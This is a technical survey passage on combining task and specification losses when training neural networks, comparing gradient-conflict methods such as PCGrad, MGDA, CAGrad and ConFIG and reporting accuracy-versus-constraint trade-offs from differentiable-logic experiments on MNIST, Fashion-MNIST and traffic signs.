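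A rule that must hold throughout an ε-ball adds a further complication because it imposes infinitely many constraints, one for each point in the ball. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, use duality theory to show that training on the worst point in the ball is equivalent to a statistical problem over probability distributions of perturbations. Intuitively, a distribution can put all its weight on the worst point, so the highest average loss over all distributions equals the loss at that point. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this theory as a foundation for gradient-based attacks and as a way to limit the drop in accuracy on unperturbed inputs that training against such attacks tends to cause.

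## When the two gradients point in opposing directions

When the one parameter in the earlier problem is between θ = 0.4 and θ = 1, any step that lowers the task loss raises the specification loss, because a single parameter can only go up or down. In a network with thousands of parameters, the two gradients may have opposite signs for some parameters, while other parameters affect only one of the losses. A step that lowers both losses therefore often exists, even when a gradient step on their weighted sum does not. Several methods compute the two gradients separately and look for such a step.

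### Conflict and size

Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. Suppose that a network has two parameters, and that at some point in training its gradients are:

g_P = ∇L_P = (1, 0) and g_C = ∇L_C = (−2.4, 3.2)

The inner product of the two gradients is −2.4, so they conflict. The conflict comes only from the first parameter, because lowering it helps the task and raising it helps the rule. The second parameter affects only the rule.

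When the weights move a small step against a vector d, each loss falls at a rate equal to the inner product of its gradient with d. With λ = 1, d is the sum of the two gradients, (−1.4, 3.2). The specification loss then falls at a rate of 13.6, while the task loss rises at a rate of 1.4.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) measures conflict separately from difference in size. Two gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, and here it is −0.6. The paper compares their sizes by 2‖g_P‖‖g_C‖/(‖g_P‖² + ‖g_C‖²), which is 1 for gradients of equal length and 0.47 here, where the lengths are 1 and 4. Changing λ, as GradNorm does, changes the lengths but never the sign of the inner product. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does no harm by itself, since the sum is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. They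 say the harm comes when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves steeply. A finite step then lowers the dominant loss by less than its gradient predicts and raises the other loss by more.

For the example pair, the task loss falls if 1 − 2.4λ is positive, and the specification loss falls if 16λ − 2.4 is positive. Both losses therefore fall for any λ between 0.15 and about 0.42. *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (2026) states that, in general, every positive weight lowers both losses unless the gradients conflict, in which case only weights within an interval do.

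The interval is simpler in terms of ρ, the length of the weighted specification gradient divided by the length of the task gradient. Both losses fall when ρ is between |cos| and 1/|cos|, which is 0.6 to 1.67 here. As the cosine approaches −1, the interval narrows to the single value ρ = 1. The gradient-ratio rule with ρ = 0.5, which Flinkow and colleagues used in 2026, therefore raises the specification loss whenever the cosine is below −0.5. In the example, the rule sets λ to 0.125 and gives d = (0.7, 0.4), which raises the specification loss at a rate of 0.4.

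### Projection: PCGrad

PCGrad, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced, leaves the gradients alone when they do not conflict. When they do, it removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other:

g_P′ = g_P − (g_P·g_C / ‖g_C‖²) g_C = (1, 0) + 0.15 × (−2.4, 3.2) = (0.64, 0.48)
g_C′ = g_C − (g_P·g_C / ‖g_P‖²) g_P = (−2.4, 3.2) + 2.4 × (1, 0) = (0, 3.2)

PCGrad updates the weights using the sum of the two projected gradients, (0.64, 3.68). The task loss falls at a rate of 0.64 and the specification loss at 10.24, which is 64% of the rates of 1 and 16 they would have if trained alone. For any two conflicting gradients, this share is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between them. The guarantee no longer holds with several rules that each have their own loss, because PCGrad then projects each gradient against the others one after another in random order, and a later projection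 can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

With PCGrad, the developer still has to choose λ. If the specification loss is multiplied by λ before projecting, the sum of the projected gradients is (1 + 2.4λ)·g_P + (0.15 + λ)·g_C. As λ goes from zero to infinity, the ratio of g_C's coefficient to g_P's rises from 0.15 to 0.42. PCGrad therefore keeps the ratio within the interval where both losses fall, and λ determines where in that interval it lies.

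Yu and colleagues also prove that, under three conditions, one PCGrad step gives a total loss no higher than a plain step does. First, the cosine must be at or below minus the size measure, as it is for the example pair (−0.6 against −0.47). Second, the curvature along the step must be a large enough fraction of the maximum curvature M. For the example pair that fraction would have to be 1.14, which is impossible. Third, the learning rate must be at least 2/M, and usually well above it. Plain gradient descent has no guarantee of lowering the loss at such rates. The theorem therefore shows that PCGrad helps when ordinary steps are too long, a problem that a smaller learning rate would also fix.

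### The shortest combination: MGDA

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) considers every mixture α·g_P + (1 − α)·g_C with α between 0 and 1, and steps against the shortest one. For two losses the answer has a closed form:

α = g_C·(g_C − g_P) / ‖g_C − g_P‖², clipped to the range 0 to 1

Here α is 18.4/21.8, or 0.84, and the mixture is (0.47, 0.50). Both losses fall at a rate of 0.47. MGDA reduces both losses at the same rate whenever α lies strictly between 0 and 1.

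Equal progress is measured in each loss's own units, which works badly for a DL2 loss. If an engineer switched the rule in the example from thousands of feet to feet, g_C would become 1,000 times longer. The specification loss would fall at a rate of about 0.64 in the new units, or 0.00064 in the old ones, so the rule would almost stop improving. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used implementation that first rescales the gradients, using their lengths and the current losses.

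A worse problem appears when the rule holds on a whole batch. The DL2 and fuzzy gradients are then zero, so the shortest mixture is also zero and MGDA makes no update. An untrained digit network already satisfies its rule, so it would never begin to learn the digits. A developer would have to use the task gradient alone on such batches.

In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured how MGDA affects a main task trained with auxiliary losses. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on a few labelled images, with two auxiliary losses on unlabelled images. With 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels, a method that adapts fixed-form weights reached 67.1%, 73.2% and 81.4% accuracy. Adding MGDA lowered these to 49.3%, 60.1% and 60.8%, which they attribute to MGDA neglecting the classification loss. PCGrad changed accuracy by less than one point.

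### A limited detour: CAGrad

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), the method that Liu and colleagues propose in the same paper, stays close to the average gradient g₀ and chooses the step that is best for whichever loss does worse:

maximise over d: min(g_P·d, g_C·d), subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c·‖g₀‖

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how far d may move from the average gradient. With c = 0 the method is ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows without limit its direction approaches MGDA's. In a large network, CAGrad solves an equivalent problem with one unknown per loss instead of one per parameter.

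In the example, g₀ is (−0.7, 1.6), with length 1.75, so at c = 0.5, d can be up to 0.87 away from g₀. The task loss improves less than the specification loss, so the best move is straight along g_P, to d = (0.17, 1.6). The task loss then falls at a rate of 0.17 and the specification loss at 4.70. For any c below 0.40, the allowed distance is too short and the task loss still rises. Liu and colleagues chose c by search, using 0.4 for photographs of rooms and 0.2 for street scenes. With c = 0.2 in the example, the task loss would rise half as fast as under the plain average.

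The table lists the steps and also includes ConFIG, a method that Liu, Chu and Thuerey (2024) introduced for physics-informed training. ConFIG finds a direction that makes the same angle with every gradient and sets the step length to the sum of the gradients' projections onto that direction.

| Method | Combined gradient | Equivalent λ | Rate for L_P | Rate for L_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1.4, 3.2) | 1 | −1.4 | 13.6 |
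| PCGrad | (0.64, 3.68) | 0.34 | 0.64 | 10.24 |
| MGDA | (0.47, 0.50) | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.17, 1.6) | 0.36 | 0.17 | 4.70 |
| ConFIG | (1, 2) | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

With two losses, each of these updates is a positive multiple of g_P plus a positive multiple of g_C. Each method therefore amounts to choosing a new λ and a step length at every update. ConFIG's λ is the ratio of the gradients' lengths, so its update has the same direction as that of the gradient-ratio rule with ρ = 1.

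### Where training stops

In the one-parameter problem with the DL2 penalty, the two gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between θ = 0.4 and θ = 1. In this range, PCGrad projects both gradients to zero and MGDA finds a mixture of them that equals zero, so both methods stop as soon as θ enters it. A run that starts at 0.8 stays at 0.8, and a run that starts at 0 stops just past 0.4.

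A point where the two gradients are exactly opposed is Pareto-stationary, meaning that no direction lowers both losses to first order. MGDA guarantees only that training reaches a Pareto-stationary point. For PCGrad with two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that training reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the cosine between the gradients is −1. They expect the second outcome to be rare in practice because mini-batch noise makes exactly opposite gradients unlikely. Liu and colleagues tested the methods on a two-parameter problem from five starting points. PCGrad and MGDA ended at different points depending on the start, and plain descent with Adam got stuck in two runs.

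CAGrad with c below 1 converges to a stationary point of the average loss if the losses are smooth. In the one-parameter problem, it slows down where the gradients oppose each other but still reaches θ = 0.5, as training with a fixed λ of 1 does. CAGrad can help training reach a minimum, but the loss weights still determine which one. A developer who wants a different balance has to weight the losses first. Unlike the multiplier methods, none of the three methods takes a tolerance τ.

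### From the edited gradient to the actual update

The plain sum needs one backward pass, because the total can be differentiated directly. PCGrad, MGDA, CAGrad and ConFIG need one backward pass per loss, and memory for each gradient. In a translation experiment, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues measured a drop from about 12 training steps per second to about 5 (*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*). The extra pass matters much less in property-driven training with a counterexample search, which already takes 60 or more passes per step.

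Most developers then pass the combined gradient to Adam, which can turn it into an update that raises one of the losses, just as Adam breaks the gradient-ratio rule's guarantee. If the specification gradient is changed to (−3.2, 2.4), for example, ConFIG's direction becomes proportional to (1, 3), which lowers both losses. But Adam's first step moves both parameters by the same amount, so the update has direction (1, 1) and the specification loss rises at a rate of 0.8. PCGrad's gradient has the same signs, so Adam's first step also raises the specification loss.

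Two recent papers on physics-informed networks address the gap between the edited gradient and the actual update. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, add three lines to ConFIG that mask the update so that it agrees with the gradients again. They report consistent improvements and describe the restored guarantee as empirical. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) treats this gap as a general flaw in conflict-free training.

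Mini-batch noise also weakens the guarantees. Suppose the true task gradient is (1, 0) but the batch gives (1, 1). The batch gradient's inner product with the logic loss gradient (−2.4, 3.2) is 0.8, so PCGrad detects no conflict and adds the two gradients unchanged. The true task loss then rises at a rate of 1.4 per unit of step size. *Careful with that Scalpel* (2024) uses a moving average of past task gradients to decide what to project away, since the average is closer to the true gradient than any single batch gradient is.

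### Giving one loss priority

The methods above treat the two losses alike. A safety rule may deserve different treatment: as long as the network violates it, every step should reduce the violation, even if the task loss rises. Van Baelen and Karsmakers (2022), in *Constraint Guided Gradient Descent*, step against:

∇L_P + 1.5 · u · max(‖∇L_P‖, m₀)

Here u is a vector of length 1 that points away from satisfying the constraints, and m₀ is a small positive constant. When every constraint holds, only the task gradient remains. If u is the specification gradient divided by its length, this is the gradient-ratio rule with ρ = 1.5 and a lower limit on the push towards satisfying the constraints. In the example, the step is (0.1, 1.2), which lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.1 and the specification loss at a rate of 3.6. If the cosine between the gradients fell below −0.67, the task loss would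 rise. The specification loss falls at every angle because the push is at least 1.5 times as long as the task gradient. With ρ = 0.5, the task loss falls at every angle instead.

In the one-parameter problem, θ falls until the logical rule holds, as it does for any ρ above 1. At θ = 1 the task gradient is zero, so the plain ratio rule would leave θ there, but m₀ moves it. Below 0.4 the task gradient pushes θ back up. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ keeps jumping between about 0.34 and 0.52, and it settles only if the learning rate shrinks.

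Van Baelen and Karsmakers prove that, with suitable learning rates, training converges to the set of parameters that satisfy the constraints on the training data, or to its edge. They assume that the task loss is smooth and that the direction u follows the shortest path from that set to the current parameters. For a neural network, knowing this path would require already having parameters that satisfy every constraint. They note that following the shortest path is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem does not bound the final task loss.

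They also give an example in which a weighted sum gets stuck outside the permitted range. The constraint allows a parameter w to lie between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4. Gradient descent on the sum can settle at 2.27, where the two gradients cancel, while their method goes to 2. However, the sum gives the constraint a weight of about 1. The task loss has a slope of −6.75 at w = 2 and the constraint function has a slope of 2, so a weight above 3.4 would also have held w at 2.

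Their experiments compare the method with the DL2 loss on two regression problems, each with 200 training examples. One network predicts the next day's lowest and highest temperatures, subject to bounds on both and the rule that the lowest cannot exceed the highest. The other predicts household expenses, whose total must not exceed income. The table shows the mean squared error and the percentage of constraints satisfied, averaged over four runs.

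| Training | Temperatures: error | Satisfied | Expenses: error | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 0.7441 | 74.90 | 0.0012 | 98.69 |
| DL2 loss | 0.0129 | 99.52 | 0.0066 | 95.87 |
| Constraint Guided Gradient Descent | 0.0079 | 99.96 | 0.0017 | 99.89 |

The priority method satisfied the most constraints in both experiments. On expenses, however, the network trained with the DL2 loss broke more constraints than the network trained without them, which suggests that the DL2 baseline had an unsuitable weight or training setup. On temperatures, the difference in error is smaller than the variation between runs.

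A dynamic barrier lets the developer choose how strongly the rule dominates. It makes the smallest change to the task gradient that lets the specification loss fall at a rate of at least φ:

λ = max(0, (φ − g_P·g_C) / ‖g_C‖²)

With φ = 1 in the example, λ is 0.21 and the task loss still falls, at a rate of 0.49. With φ = 8, λ is 0.65 and the task loss rises at a rate of 0.56. *Text2Data* (2024) uses this approach to fine-tune a generative model on labelled data while keeping a loss from its earlier training below a threshold. While that loss is above the threshold, reducing it takes priority, and the new objective improves only as far as it does not interfere. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this λ depends only on the current gradients and does not accumulate past violations. The formula divides by the squared length of g_C, which becomes a problem when few images in a batch break the rule.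 *Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (2026) adds a constant to the denominator in its analysis of noisy gradients.

Other methods give priority to the task loss. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) uses the auxiliary gradient only when it also lowers the main loss. In the example, this gives d = (1, 0), and the specification loss rises at a rate of 2.4. *Careful with that Scalpel* keeps the whole main gradient and adds only the part of the auxiliary gradient at right angles to it. This gives d = (1, 3.2), so the task loss falls as fast as it would without the rule, and the specification loss falls at a rate of 7.84.

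*CORD* (2026) trains agents with reinforcement learning and imitation of another model at the same time, and the developer chooses which gradient to leave unchanged. Leaving the rule's gradient unchanged in the example would give d = (−1.76, 3.68). The specification loss would fall at its full rate of 16, but the task loss would rise at a rate of 1.76, faster than under the plain sum.

### Well-tuned fixed weights do as well

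Two large studies from 2022 question whether editing gradients is worthwhile. Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and several related methods with the unweighted sum of the losses. They gave every method standard regularisation, such as dropout and early stopping, and chose models on separate validation data. On a dataset of superimposed digits, the confidence intervals of all methods overlapped over ten runs. Across their image and robot-control benchmarks, no method consistently beat the unweighted sum. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods mostly reduce overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do.

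Xin and colleagues varied the weights instead. They trained networks to translate English into French and Chinese, and changed the share of French examples from 10% to 90% to trace out a front of possible trade-offs between the two languages. MGDA, PCGrad, GradNorm and two other methods all reached that front but did not improve on it. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights.

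The adaptive methods compared less well with fixed weights when Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had only 610,000 examples against 40.9 million for French. Fixed weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages at once, while the adaptive methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse. The researchers also used the compute saved by skipping the extra backward passes to train a larger network with fixed weights. It trained at about the same speed as the small network with MGDA and improved the whole Pareto front.

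*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* proved the main theoretical reply, that fixed weights can miss parts of a non-convex Pareto front. Other methods could therefore have an advantage over fixed weights, but the proof doesn't show that any particular method does. PCGrad and MGDA may stop at a network that no weight selects, such as network B in the earlier example, but the developer can't control whether they do. CAGrad with c below 1 targets the same minima as a fixed weight.

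A sweep needs one run per weight, and *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* points out that even experienced practitioners find good weights hard to choose, so a single run that lands on the front has some value. In the translation experiments, however, that run ended close to equal weights. Equal weights are a reasonable guess for two languages measured by the same kind of loss, but they have no particular meaning for a specification loss, because its size depends on the logic and the units.

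The critique is also limited to labelled tasks whose gradients last throughout training. A specification loss, by contrast, can start at zero, jump when the network begins to tell its inputs apart, and vanish on batches without violations. An adaptive λ would probably vary much more under those conditions than it did in translation, and whether that would help is an open question.

### Evidence from rules, robustness and physics

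Of the experiments in this section, only those by Van Baelen and Karsmakers compare a conflict-handling update with a differentiable-logic loss. Other neurosymbolic work considers conflict between rules. In *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) first treat the parts of a rule as independent, then restore the dependencies between the pairs that cause the largest errors. They find these pairs with a measure that can be read as how well the gradients align. *Integration Matters* (2026) applies a PCGrad-style projection to two constraint losses in a generative diffusion model.

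Adversarial training resembles training with a logical rule over an ε-ball, because both use the worst nearby image. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) report, from theory and experiments, that the gradients of the ordinary and adversarial losses conflict more as the attack budget (which corresponds to ε) grows. They replace the fixed weighting of the two losses with one that depends on the conflict, and report better trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. If the finding carries over to logical rules, a weight that works at ε = 0.1 could fail at ε = 0.4.

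*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) studies a loss that penalises a network for responding differently to an image and its altered copy, much like the digit rule. In a CIFAR-10 network, about 50% of the parameters had conflicting gradients at every batch size. The paper presents this as evidence that conflict could be a basic cause of the trade-off. But if conflict means that the two gradients have opposite signs at a parameter, unrelated gradients would also conflict at about half of the parameters. The share seemed to rise with larger batches, which is stronger evidence because their gradients are less noisy.

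Most of the recent work is on physics-informed neural networks, which learn the solution of a differential equation by minimising one loss for violations of the equation and others for the initial and boundary conditions. Liu, Chu and Thuerey report that ConFIG consistently outperformed their baselines on these problems. Menon, Tezaur and Jagtap (2026), in *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients*, split a region into parts, train a network on each, and add losses that make the networks' solutions agree where the parts meet. PCGrad and ConFIG did worse in some of these cases, such as three-dimensional regions with several overlapping interfaces, and a normalised version of PCGrad had the lowest error throughout.

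For two losses, projecting and normalising the gradients, in either order, gives the same direction as ConFIG, so the two methods' directions can differ only with three or more losses. Menon and colleagues also found that a badly placed interface leads to a trivial, physically wrong solution whether or not the developer edits the gradients.

When a physics problem has a solution, that solution satisfies both the equation and the boundary conditions, so all the losses can reach zero together and gradient conflict is only an obstacle during training. Most logical rules lack this guarantee. A rule may contradict some of the labels or require more robustness than the network can combine with accuracy. The conflict then remains at the optimum whichever update direction is chosen, and the developer has to decide how much to let one loss rise to lower the other.

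## How much accuracy is given up for how much satisfaction

When a rule conflicts with the data, a network can satisfy the rule better only by fitting the data worse. Most published measurements of this trade-off come from the Maynooth group and its collaborators, who trained small networks with and without a specification loss and compared them on test data. Adding the loss did not reduce accuracy in some of their experiments, but reduced it by more than ten percentage points in others.

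### Stable outputs and traffic-sign groups

In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks for 50 epochs and used GradNorm to set the weight. They applied the digit rule from the first section, which limits how far any output may move within the ε-ball, to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For traffic signs, they required the total probability of each of six groups of signs to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98 throughout the ball. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are differences from the network trained on data alone.

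| Images and rule | Training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint security | Accuracy lost | Security gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, stable outputs (ε = 0.4, δ = 0.1) | Data only | 99.17 | 0.02 | – | – |
| | DL2 | 92.97 | 80.82 | 6.20 | 80.80 |
| | Fuzzy | 91.02 | 93.47 | 8.15 | 93.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST, stable outputs (ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1) | Data only | 89.79 | 0.02 | – | – |
| | DL2 | 79.22 | 58.14 | 10.57 | 58.12 |
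| | Fuzzy | 75.23 | 86.89 | 14.56 | 86.87 |
| Traffic signs, groups (ε = 16/255) | Data only | 98.66 | 63.61 | – | – |
| | DL2 | 98.27 | 88.61 | 0.39 | 25.00 |
| | Gödel | 98.32 | 93.58 | 0.34 | 29.97 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 98.05 | 94.21 | 0.61 | 30.60 |

The network trained with fuzzy logic is eight points less accurate on MNIST, which is more than a tenfold increase in errors. It misclassifies 898 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 83 for the network trained on data alone. On traffic signs, the Łukasiewicz network's error rate rises only from 1.34% to 1.95%.

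Each row describes the epoch, among the last five, with the highest product of prediction accuracy and constraint security. A less accurate network can have a higher product if its security is much higher. On MNIST, the product is 0.85 for the fuzzy network and 0.75 for the DL2 network, although the DL2 network is more accurate. A developer who needs at least 95% accuracy on MNIST would reject both. The study did not vary the balance between the losses for a given logic, so it gives only one point on each logic's trade-off curve.

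### The price of a proof

In their 2026 study, Flinkow and colleagues also measured verified satisfaction. They set ρ to 0.5 for every logic and trained each network five times for 100 epochs. One of their rules, for Fashion-MNIST, requires the score of the correct class to stay above the scores of all footwear classes when the image shows clothing, and above those of all clothing classes when it shows footwear. The network may therefore confuse a shirt with a coat but not with a boot. Another rule requires the correct digit to keep the highest score on MNIST.

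The best results came from Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which combines the losses a and b of the two sides of an "and" as (1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)). When p is large, the result is close to the larger loss, and almost all of the gradient goes to the side with that loss. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0, the second side receives 27% of the gradient at p = 1 and less than 0.01% at p = 10. The table shows means and standard deviations over the five runs.

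| Rule | Training | Prediction accuracy | Verified satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear, ε = 0.1 | Data only | 87.4 ± 0.5 | 19.0 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 ± 0.8 | 31.0 ± 19.0 |
| | QLL, p = 10 | 85.3 ± 1.0 | 88.0 ± 11.4 |
| | QLL, p = 1 | 84.4 ± 1.2 | 97.4 ± 2.5 |
| Correct digit highest, ε = 0.2 | Data only | 97.6 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 10.4 ± 21.6 |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 96.1 ± 0.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 |

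On the clothing rule, QLL with p = 1 loses 3.0 points of accuracy and gains 78.4 points of verified satisfaction. On the digit rule, it loses 1.5 points and gains 46.0, but the result varies greatly between runs, and the verifier ran out of time on another 30% of the images. DL2's figures on the digit rule are consistent with one run producing proofs for about half of the images and the other runs for almost none.

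Training with a logical loss can lower accuracy without producing any proofs. When Flinkow and colleagues applied the second rule to Fashion-MNIST, DL2 lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and the logic named after Signal Temporal Logic lowered it by 2.8, but the verifier did not prove the rule for any image with either. With QLL, it proved the rule for 23.2% of images.

### Whether the rule agrees with the labels

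Enforcing the traffic-sign rule sacrifices little accuracy because minimising the task loss also helps satisfy the rule. Cross-entropy trains the network to give the correct sign a probability close to 1. The total probability for that sign's group is then close to 1 and every other group's total is close to 0, as the rule requires. The rule for stable outputs conflicts with the task loss because it favours constant outputs, while the network must vary its outputs to reduce cross-entropy.

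The constraint accuracy of a network trained on data alone indicates how far the data already support a rule. In the first table, this was 96.64% for the traffic signs, 79.41% for MNIST and 55.81% for Fashion-MNIST, and the loss in task accuracy rose in the same order. This pattern does not hold for rules of the form "if A then B". On MNIST, the network trained on data alone satisfied a rule about even and odd digits on only 29.08% of random nearby images, yet adding the rule hardly changed task accuracy. This is partly because training can satisfy such a rule by making A false.

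Some rules barely reduce accuracy because the network can satisfy them without changing its predictions. In the 2026 study, Flinkow and colleagues also required the raw score of the correct class to stay above a fixed threshold. On MNIST, QLL raised verified satisfaction of this rule from 2.0% to 93.4%, while accuracy fell from 97.6% to 97.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, verified satisfaction rose from 0% to 99.0%, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Adding the same number to all ten raw scores leaves the ten probabilities unchanged, so a network can satisfy the rule by raising every score. Meeting the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the network keeps choosing the right class.

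A rule can be hard to satisfy even when every correct label obeys it. A die never shows two opposite faces at once, so no correct label breaks a rule against predicting both. On photographs of dice, QLL with p = 2 raised verified satisfaction of this rule from 12.4% to 82.9%, and accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 83.8% for training on data alone. Every correct label also obeys a stricter rule, which requires the network to predict exactly one face of each opposite pair. QLL with p = 5 raised verified satisfaction of that rule only from 6.2% to 14.7%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which is well within the variation between runs. The test set has only 68 photographs, so each one counts for about 1.5 points of verified satisfaction in a run.

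### The radius

A larger ε makes a rule harder to satisfy because the ball contains more images. Beyond a certain radius, the rule can contradict the labels. For example, a network may correctly and confidently classify a photograph of a stop sign and one of a speed limit sign. If no pixel differs between them by more than 2ε, the image halfway between them lies in both balls, so every image on the straight line between them lies in at least one ball. The total probability of the speed limit group is at most 0.02 at one end of the line and at least 0.98 at the other. A neural network's output changes continuously, so the total passes through 0.5 somewhere on the line, and the network breaks the rule there.

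The traffic-sign experiment has two versions with very different radii. Flinkow and colleagues used ε = 0.6 in the first version of their 2024 comparison. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the balls around any two photographs overlap at this radius, so no network could obey the rule around every photograph and also recognise signs from more than one group. *Differentiable Logics for Machine Learning*, a 2024 poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, gives the results for all five logics. The column for the rule shows what they call constraint accuracy.

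| Training | Constraint accuracy | Prediction accuracy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 22.15 | 56.73 | – |
| Gödel | 99.39 | 34.76 | 21.97 |
| Yager | 90.06 | 33.44 | 23.29 |
| DL2 | 84.12 | 31.92 | 24.81 |
| Reichenbach | 79.76 | 28.00 | 28.73 |
| Łukasiewicz | 74.54 | 34.13 | 22.60 |

The rule lowered accuracy by 22 to 29 points here, compared with less than one point in the revised version at ε = 16/255 (about 0.06). At the smaller radius, the balls around two images overlap only if no pixel differs by more than about 0.13, and few photographs of different signs are that similar.

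The difference in ε may not explain the whole change. The revised version defines prediction accuracy as the share of unaltered test images classified correctly, but neither the first version's description of its set-up nor the poster specifies which images were used. Training on data alone does not involve ε, yet the network trained this way reached only 56.73% here, compared with 94.68% in another traffic-sign experiment on the same poster. Either the researchers measured accuracy on altered images or the training settings differed. The two versions also used different network designs, optimisers and counterexample searches.

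The verification experiment from the first section isolates the effect of the radius more cleanly, but only the effect on satisfaction. Flinkow and colleagues trained two of the three small MNIST networks with the raw-score rule at ε = 0.4, then tried to verify all three at five radii. The table shows the percentage of 500 images for which they found a proof, counting timeouts as unproven.

| Radius checked | Data only (accuracy 96.50%) | DL2 (93.07%) | Fuzzy (94.87%) |
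|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.0 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 76.8 | 73.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 36.6 | 31.4 |
| 0.35 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 5.4 |

Training with DL2 lost 3.4 points of accuracy and gave proofs for nearly all images at a radius of 0.1, but for only about one in seven at 0.4. Training at a smaller radius might have given the same proofs at 0.1 with a smaller loss of accuracy. None of these studies trained the same network on the same rule at several radii, so how accuracy changes with the radius ε remains unmeasured.

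### The threshold and the size of the network

The threshold δ in the rule for stable outputs sets how much the network's confidence may vary. With δ = 0.1, a network breaks this rule if its probability for the correct digit drops from 0.99 to 0.85 inside the ball, even though it still reads the digit correctly and so satisfies the rule that the correct digit must have the highest score.

When the radius is large, a strict threshold raises the task loss even if it does not lower accuracy. In the extreme case of ε = 0.5, a uniformly grey image lies in the ball around every MNIST image, so a network that obeys the rule everywhere has to keep every output within δ of its output for the grey image. The ten probabilities for the grey image add up to 1, so if all ten digits are equally common, the network can give the correct digit a probability of at most 0.1 + δ on average. At δ = 0.1, this limit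 is 0.2, and the average cross-entropy is at least 1.61, compared with 2.30 for a network that gives every digit the same probability. The network could still classify every image correctly by giving the correct digit 0.2 and each other digit 0.089, but with such small gaps between the probabilities, small errors would change the answer.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of the threshold δ, because other settings changed with it. In their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues used a stricter δ of 0.05 and a smaller radius of 0.3 on MNIST than in the 2024 comparison, and trained the networks for twice as many epochs. DL2's accuracy loss fell from 6.2 points to 2.3, and its constraint security rose to 92.38%. Fuzzy logic's accuracy loss rose from 8.2 points to 13.0.

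There is even less evidence on network size. A larger network is more likely to have parameter settings that both fit the data and satisfy the rule, which is consistent with Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem. But the Maynooth studies did not vary network size while keeping the rule fixed. In the 2026 study, Flinkow and colleagues chose small networks so that the verifier could finish, and they say they did not aim for the best possible accuracy. The accuracy losses they report may therefore be greater than those for larger networks.

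### Is the loss unavoidable?

The 2024 comparison and the 2025 framework each use a single sentence to attribute the loss in accuracy to an effect that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) first reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. On this view, accuracy and stability under small changes are partly incompatible.

For example, suppose each input has two features and the label is + or −. The first feature is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time. The second is 0.1 or −0.1, and its sign always matches. A classifier that reads only the second feature is always right. But a change of at most ε = 0.2 can flip the sign of the second feature but not the first. A classifier that has to give the same answer throughout each ε-ball must therefore ignore the second feature, so it can be right at most 95% of the time, whatever the choice of λ or training method.

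This conflict arises because the balls of inputs with different labels overlap. If they do not overlap, some function gives the correct label throughout every ball without losing accuracy on those inputs. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so two images of different digits almost always differ by more than 0.8 in at least one pixel. Few balls therefore overlap at ε = 0.4, and overlap alone probably does not explain the losses of six to eight points on MNIST. It may still be hard to find such a function with a small network and a limited number of images, and the function also has to work on new images.

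The results at ε = 0.3 are the clearest evidence that some of the accuracy loss is avoidable. Constraint security was 92.38% with DL2 and 92.18% with fuzzy logic, but accuracy was 96.96% with DL2 and 86.27% with fuzzy logic. If the attack measured the two networks equally well, the rule itself explains at most 2.3 of the 13.0 points that the fuzzy network lost, and the other 10.7 come from the logic, the weight that GradNorm assigned, or chance. Xue and colleagues' work on adversarial training also suggests that some loss is avoidable, because it achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness through weighting alone.

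The rule may also contain nothing useful for the task. The rule for stable outputs, for example, gives no information about which digit an image shows. It can help the network classify only by discouraging overfitting, and any weight it receives leaves less for the labels. A rule about how classes relate, however, can supply knowledge that a small or unreliable dataset lacks.

### Rules that leave accuracy unchanged or raise it

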